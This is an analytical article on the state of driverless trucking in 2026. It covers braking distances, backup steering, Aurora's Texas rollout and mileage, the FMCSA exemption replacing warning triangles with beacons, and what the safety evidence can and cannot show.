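*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

At 65 mph, *v* is 29 metres per second. Truck brakes use compressed air, which takes roughly half a second to build up pressure at the wheels, so the truck's delay in the table is longer than the car's. The truck's braking rates are rough assumptions, because loads, tyres and brakes vary.

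| Vehicle at 65 mph | Delay | Braking (m/s²) | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, dry road | 0.5 s | 7 | 75 m |
| Loaded truck, dry road | 1 s | 4 | 135 m |
| Loaded truck, wet road | 1 s | 2.5 | 200 m |
| Loaded truck, braking gently | 1 s | 2 | 240 m |

A truck whose sensors first detected a stopped car 100 metres ahead on a dry road would hit it at about 37 mph, while a car in the same position would stop 25 metres short of it. At 37 mph, the truck would still carry about six times the energy of a two-tonne car at 65 mph.

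The last row of the table matters most in daily driving. A truck that brakes hard for every doubtful object may shift its load or cause a crash behind it, so the software should detect objects early enough to slow down gently. That requires a detection range of at least 240 metres.

Small objects are hard to detect that far away. If a lidar sends out one pulse every tenth of a degree, horizontally and vertically, about 17 pulses will hit a strip of tyre one metre wide and 30 centimetres high at 75 metres. At 240 metres, fewer than two will. One or two points could be noise, so the software has to wait for more, and the truck travels 29 metres every second it waits. A lidar that concentrates its pulses on the road ahead will hit the tyre with more of them. The truck can also change lanes to avoid the tyre without braking hard, if the next lane has a gap long enough for a 21-metre truck.

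The same formula gives a safe speed in fog. If visibility is 50 metres and the road is dry, the car can drive at up to 52 mph and still stop within the distance it can see, but the truck has to slow to 37 mph.

### The trailer and the backup systems

In a slow turn, a trailer's wheels run closer to the inside of the bend than the cab does. If the hitch follows a circle of radius *R* and the trailer's wheels are a distance *L* behind it, they cut the corner by about

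*R* − √(*R*² − *L*²)

With *L* at 12 metres and an exit ramp with a radius of 100 metres, this comes to 0.7 metres. A truck 2.6 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has half a metre to spare on each side. Software that kept the cab centred, as a car's lane keeping does, would put the trailer over the line or into a row of cones. Truck software has to steer the cab towards the outside of the bend instead.

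A truck that weighs 36 tonnes full may weigh 15 tonnes empty, so the same braking force slows it at very different rates. Hauliers also swap trailers between trips, and each trailer has its own tyres, brakes and lights. A human driver walks around the truck before setting off and may notice a soft tyre. A driverless service needs a person at the depot to do that, or sensors that detect such faults on the road.

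The driver of an ordinary truck is also its backup for some mechanical failures. If the power steering fails, the driver may still be able to turn the wheel by force. A driverless truck needs a second way to steer and brake, with its own computer and power supply. It may also need to keep driving for a while after a fault, because a bridge or roadworks can leave a freeway without a usable shoulder for two miles, which takes almost two minutes to cover at 65 mph. If the truck stopped in its lane, fast traffic could hit a stationary 36-tonne vehicle.

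If a steering controller fails once in 100,000 hours and the truck then needs two minutes to reach a safe place, the chance that an equally reliable, independent backup fails in those two minutes is about one in 3 million. Shared faults are a much bigger risk. If 1% of failures also disable the backup, for instance because both controllers use the same power cable, the truck loses its steering once in 10 million hours. A fleet of 30,000 trucks that each drove 200,000 miles a year would spend about 100 million hours on the road, and about ten of them would lose their steering every year.

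### The companies that gave up

In June 2019, Starsky Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, drove a truck with nobody inside about nine miles on a Florida highway. A remote driver handled part of the trip. The company closed the following year. In a 2020 essay, *The End of Starsky Robotics*, its founder, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, argued that machine learning had not lived up to expectations because each further improvement cost far more than the last. He also complained that investors rewarded new features and showed little interest in the slow work of making a truck safe.

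A founder has an incentive to blame investors, but his first argument is consistent with the long tail of edge cases. His solution was to have people drive the hardest parts of each trip remotely, but signal delays make that risky at freeway speed.

Other companies left the business after Starsky. Embark sold itself to a software company in 2023, and Waymo set aside its truck programme that summer to concentrate on taxis. TuSimple ran a truck with no one on board in Arizona in 2021 but began winding down its American operations two years later. These companies stopped before they had a driverless freight service to sell, so their exits are at least as much evidence of high development costs as of any limit in the software.

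Aurora turned driverless truck trips into a regular commercial service. ABC15 (2026) credits it with operating the first completely driverless truck on a public road, but Starsky and TuSimple ran such trucks on public roads years earlier, in demonstrations.

### Aurora's expansion from Dallas

Aurora began driverless service on 27 April 2025 on Interstate 45 between Dallas and Houston. Some early trips had a person in the back seat, and others had nobody on board. On 16 May, Aurora announced that it would put a person back in the driver's seat because the truck's manufacturer, Paccar, had requested it, according to Land Line's *Aurora says DOT has approved its warning device exemption* (2025).

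ABC15 reports that Paccar wanted the observer there while the truck still contained prototype parts. Aurora said there was no safety or technical problem, and that the observer did not interact with the truck and could have sat in any seat. Both accounts can be true, since a manufacturer may want someone in the driver's seat until it has approved every part, even if nothing has gone wrong. If the observers never touched the controls, the miles still count as evidence about the software, but Aurora is outsiders' only source for that claim.

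*Driverless freight hits a new milestone with Aurora's 1,000-mile route* (Jacobs, 2026) describes how Aurora's first software release covered daytime driving between Dallas and Houston, and later ones added night driving, the route west to El Paso and then a wider range of terrain and climate. The 1,000-mile route runs from Fort Worth to Phoenix and takes about 15 hours, which Jacobs puts at about half the time a human driver would legally need. US rules allow 11 hours of driving, with a half-hour break, before a ten-hour rest, so a lone driver at the same speed would take about 25.5 hours. The saving is therefore closer to 40%, still a large commercial advantage. Two drivers taking turns could match much of it, but the haulier would have to pay both.

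In February, Aurora (2026) promised to launch trucks without an observer in the second quarter of the year. It launched them on the Dallas–Houston route on 22 July, three weeks late. The trucks are International LT models with Aurora's second-generation hardware, designed to last a million miles and cost at least 50% less. The company Roush installs the hardware and the backup systems. On some trips, a member of Aurora's roadside assistance team may still ride in the rear seat, but does not drive or supervise (Lockridge, 2026, *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*).

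The figures below show how Aurora's reported total of driverless miles has grown. The first two come from Aurora's *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) and *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026), the next two from a Morgan Stanley note quoted by FreightWaves, and the last from a company post quoted by Financial Express.

| Date | Driverless miles since launch |
|---|---|
| Early October 2025 | 100,000 |
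| January 2026 | more than 250,000 |
| April 2026 | 370,000 |
| End of June 2026 | nearly 440,000 |
| 8 October 2026 | more than 500,000 |

Aurora's total grew by about 150,000 miles between October and January, but apparently by only a little over 60,000 in the 100 days to 8 October. That is around 600 miles a day for the whole fleet, and one busy truck could drive nearly that far. The actual total may be somewhat higher than the reported "more than 500,000". Aurora may also have held trucks back for the change of hardware or used them for supervised testing. Still, the public figures do not show that the service was expanding quickly in the summer of 2026.

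Driving is also only part of a trucker's job. Aurora wrote in its *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) that it had recently begun supervised tests of weigh stations and of refuelling at truck stops. Financial Express reports that the trucks cannot sound their horns by themselves. These gaps need not prevent a service between two depots, but they limit where the trucks can go without staff waiting for them.

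### What did the safety review check?

Before each expansion, Aurora updates its safety case, the argument that its trucks are acceptably safe. The safety case divides that general claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough to test. Aurora's published framework has five main branches. The truck must drive well when everything works, stay safe when something fails, and withstand misuse and unavoidable hazards. The company must also keep improving the system and be trustworthy.

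One narrow claim might be that a loaded truck stops in time for a car standing in its lane at night. To support it, engineers need evidence that the sensors detect the car from far enough away, that the software reacts quickly enough and that the brakes slow the truck at the assumed rate. The evidence can come from track tests, simulation and supervised driving. Engineers also have to state the conditions, such as a dry road or a maximum load, because a test on dry asphalt doesn't show how well the truck stops in rain. Aurora "closes" its safety case when it judges that every claim has enough support. A new route, night driving or different hardware can change the assumptions, so engineers have to review the affected claims again.

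A safety case is useful because it shows where the evidence is thin, but its strength depends on many judgements. If an argument needed 100 independent claims to be true and the engineers were 99.9% sure of each, they could be only about 90% sure that all of them were true, and the argument still wouldn't cover hazards that nobody had thought of.

Aurora hired an outside safety firm called Edge Case, which reviewed its safety case in 2026. Lockridge quotes Aurora as saying the firm confirmed that the case was "well-structured, substantively aligned with leading industry best practices, and actively maintained". These judgements are about how Aurora builds its argument and keeps it up to date. They are useful because a badly organised case can hide gaps, but they don't show that the trucks are safe. A well-structured argument can still rest on a wrong measurement, and nothing in the quotation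 suggests that Edge Case repeated the braking tests, measured the sensors' range or rode along to count errors. The public also has only Aurora's summary of the review.

Federal law may not add much of a check. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill before Congress, would require companies to write a safety case, which is an argument that their vehicles are safe. But the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents small trucking businesses, objects that the government would not have to verify it. Companies would not have to submit it before putting trucks on the road either, the association says in Land Line's *OOIDA on driverless truck exemption* (2026). A safety case checked only by the company that wrote it gives other road users little protection. OOIDA's members stand to lose work to driverless trucks, but that does not make its criticism less valid.

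### Kodiak, Volvo and Waabi

Aurora's nearest American competitor is Kodiak, which delivered more than 1,300 loads for IKEA over four years with a safety observer on board. Land Line's *Expect to see more driverless trucks in 2027* (2026) reports that Kodiak now plans to make such deliveries with nobody in the cab and in the autumn described itself as "only months away". In September, Kodiak said its trucks were completing the Dallas–Houston run without the observer taking control. It planned to remove the observer by the end of 2026.

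That is a good sign, but its strength depends on the number of runs. Ten trips of about 240 miles without a takeover would still be consistent with a rate of one takeover per 800 miles, while 1,000 such trips would rule out a rate higher than one per 80,000 miles.

Volvo builds trucks with backup systems and supplies them to software developers, including Aurora. FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reported in October that Volvo and its partners had launched a service in Texas. In July, Morgan Stanley expected Volvo to begin driverless operation in the first quarter of 2027, but noted that neither Volvo nor Paccar had yet fully approved running their trucks without a human observer. The Canadian company Waabi had planned a driverless launch for 2025. According to Financial Express, the Wall Street Journal listed Waabi in the autumn of 2026 among the companies "testing or deploying" trucks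 in the southern states, but that wording leaves its progress unclear.

Recent promises have been more modest than Tesla's for its robotaxis, and Aurora has come closer to keeping them.

| Promise | What happened |
|---|---|
| Aurora, October 2025: 10 driverless trucks by the end of the year | 10 in operation by early 2026 |
| Aurora, February 2026: trucks without an observer by the end of June | Launched on 22 July |
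| Aurora, February 2026: more than 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year | Slightly more than 20 of the new trucks built by 28 October |
| Kodiak, September 2026: no observer between Dallas and Houston by the end of the year | Still planned in October |

Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025) is the source for the first promise. Aurora had five trucks operating at the time.

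### Why did warning triangles hold up driverless trucks?

A truck with nobody on board cannot put out the warning devices that federal rules require when a truck stops on an American highway or its shoulder. The rules give a driver ten minutes to place three devices, usually reflective triangles. One goes about 10 feet from the truck and the others about 100 feet away, in front and behind. Near a bend or the crest of a hill, the driver has to place a triangle 100 to 500 feet away in the direction of the obstructed view.

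Aurora and Waymo asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking, for permission to use flashing amber lights on the cab instead of the required warning devices. FMCSA refused in December 2024 because it considered the request too broad and without the monitoring needed to ensure safety. Aurora sued, then dropped the case after the agency granted a three-month waiver starting 10 October 2025 (*Waiver of Warning Device Requirements*, 2025). Further waivers followed, and on 7 October 2026 the agency granted a five-year exemption. Other companies with Level 4 trucks can use the exemption if they notify FMCSA, and Kodiak intends to.

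The flashing beacons that replace warning triangles must be visible from the front and rear and start within five minutes of a stop, while the ordinary hazard lights stay on. Companies must report on their operations every year and report within five days any crash that happens while the beacons are required (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles with flashing beacons*). The exemption covers only the warning devices, so it does not mean that federal regulators have judged that the trucks drive safely.

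There is a good case for the lights because they can start flashing before a driver would have found the triangles, they do not blow over, and nobody has to walk along a freeway to place them. The main objection concerns distance. Land Line's *OOIDA pokes holes in driverless truck exemption request* (2026) quotes Michael Eaton, who commented on the proposal, as writing that the core function of triangles is "not simply visibility, but advance warning distance".

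The stopping distances support him. If a bend hides a stopped truck until an approaching truck is 100 metres away, the approaching driver will see the flashing lights on the cab too late to stop from 65 mph. A triangle 500 feet (152 metres) behind the stopped truck would give that driver another five seconds of warning, enough to stop even on a wet road. A driverless truck could reduce the danger by stopping on a straight stretch, but one with a failed engine or a burst tyre may not be able to reach one. The flashing lights could also confuse other vehicles' software, as emergency lights did in Ben-Gurion University's experiments.

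The evidence from Aurora's first waiver does little to settle the matter. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026), the notice of Aurora's application, reports that 34 trucks drove more than 500,000 miles in three months, most of it presumably with people on board. The lights were on for nearly ten hours in total, without a malfunction or a collision. By the rule of three, ten hours without a collision exclude only rates above about one collision every three hours. Aurora also submitted two studies from 2022, its own and one sponsored by Waymo. OOIDA replied that the studies did not cover the range of weather, roads and lighting that trucks meet.

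OOIDA also asked what would happen if the lights failed or the truck lay on its side. According to Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026), FMCSA answered that triangles also fall over or end up in the wrong place, and that it had no data suggesting that the lights fail more often. But the law allows an exemption only if it would probably be at least as safe as the existing rule, so a lack of data should not count in the applicant's favour. The decision looks reasonable for a few hundred trucks whose operators must report every crash, but it is harder to justify for 30,000. If each of those trucks drove 200,000 miles a year and stopped as often per mile as Aurora's did during the waiver, about 14 would be stopped beside a road with their lights flashing at any given moment.

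Safety groups opposed the exemption for the broader reason that companies had published so little about how their trucks perform. The Truck Safety Coalition called it "regulatory malpractice" on those grounds. A freight driver, Kostas Giannoulias, had also challenged the earlier waivers in court. On 5 October the court declined to suspend them, and he asked it to reconsider the same day, citing internal documents that he said an Aurora employee had supplied. Aurora asked the court to seal the documents. The allegations concern the company's operations and employee safety, but nobody outside the case can yet judge them.

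### What do 500,000 miles prove?

If Aurora's trucks had driven 500,000 miles without a crash, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that their true crash rate was no more than one per 167,000 miles. A typical American car is in a police-reported crash about once every 300,000 miles, and vehicles crashing at that rate would have about a 19% chance of driving 500,000 miles without one. Freeways are also safer per mile than other roads, so a clean record on them is even weaker evidence of safety.

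Aurora's October 2025 shareholder letter reports no collisions "attributed" to its software. That doesn't rule out collisions that somebody else caused, which human benchmarks normally include. The mileage total also combines several software releases and two generations of hardware. Trucks have run without an observer only since late July, so those trips can account for only part of the roughly 60,000 miles added over the summer. Even 60,000 miles without a crash would rule out only crash rates higher than one per 20,000 miles.

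Deaths take far longer to assess, and they matter more for a 36-tonne vehicle. It would take 300 million miles without a death to show that the rate is below one per 100 million miles, slightly better than the American average for all vehicles. This table shows how long fleets of different sizes would take to cover that distance if each truck drove 200,000 miles a year.

| Trucks | Miles per year | Time to reach 300 million miles |
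|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40 million | 7.5 years |
| 2,000 | 400 million | 9 months |
| 30,000 | 6 billion | 18 days |

Driving 200,000 miles a year means averaging about 550 miles every day, which is plausible for a truck with no driver who needs sleep but well above recent use. At the pace of the 34 trucks in the waiver period, about 58,000 miles a year each, 200 trucks would need 26 years.

Aurora therefore cannot wait for statistically reliable data on deaths before it expands. It could expand in steps, pausing at each to check the less severe events that occur sooner, such as minor collisions, hard braking and stops in a lane with moving traffic. This would work better if companies published counts of these events along with miles driven, so that someone outside the company could decide whether the next step was justified.

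### What else limits the number of trucks?

In late 2026, manufacturing was the most immediate obstacle to Aurora's target of 200 trucks. finanzen.at's *Aurora* (2026) reports that late hardware deliveries and quality checks on components had slowed assembly. Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production* (2026) says the company expected to reach a production rate of 20 trucks a week in early December. If output rose steadily to that rate after 28 October and then held, Aurora would have about 155 of the new trucks at the end of the year. It could come closer to 200 by counting its older trucks, but it would still have to put all the trucks into driverless service.

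Meeting the 2030 target means growing from 200 trucks to 30,000 in four years, or multiplying the fleet by about 3.5 every year. Roush's line, at 1,000 trucks a year, would add only 4,000 in that time. The rest would have to come from the truck makers' own assembly lines with the backup steering, brakes and sensors already installed, and Paccar and Volvo would have to approve those trucks to run without an observer. That approval also depends partly on reliability, since a manufacturer whose name is on the truck has good reason to wait for more evidence.

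Profitability is also uncertain. Aurora lost $816 million in 2025 on revenue of $3 million. RTTNews' *Aurora Innovation, Inc. Q3 Loss Widens* (2026) reports a further loss of $234 million for the third quarter of 2026, again on revenue of $3 million. Companies expect driverless trucks to compete with ordinary ones on cost by 2028, according to the Wall Street Journal. A driverless truck saves a driver's wages and can run for more hours a day, but its operator has to pay for the extra hardware, remote staff, roadside assistance and insurance.

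Demand seems real, though less certain than some reports imply. Land Line writes that Charger Logistics "has agreed" to own and operate 500 trucks with Aurora's system, with deliveries in 2027 and 2028, but *Aurora Innovation Aktie* (2026), an article on a German investors' website, reports that the agreement is a letter of intent that binds neither side. The same article reports that Aurora still had more than a billion dollars in cash and short-term investments. At the third quarter's rate of loss, a billion dollars would last a little over a year, or somewhat longer because accounting losses usually include some noncash expenses. Aurora will probably need more money from investors before its trucks have driven anywhere near 300 million miles.
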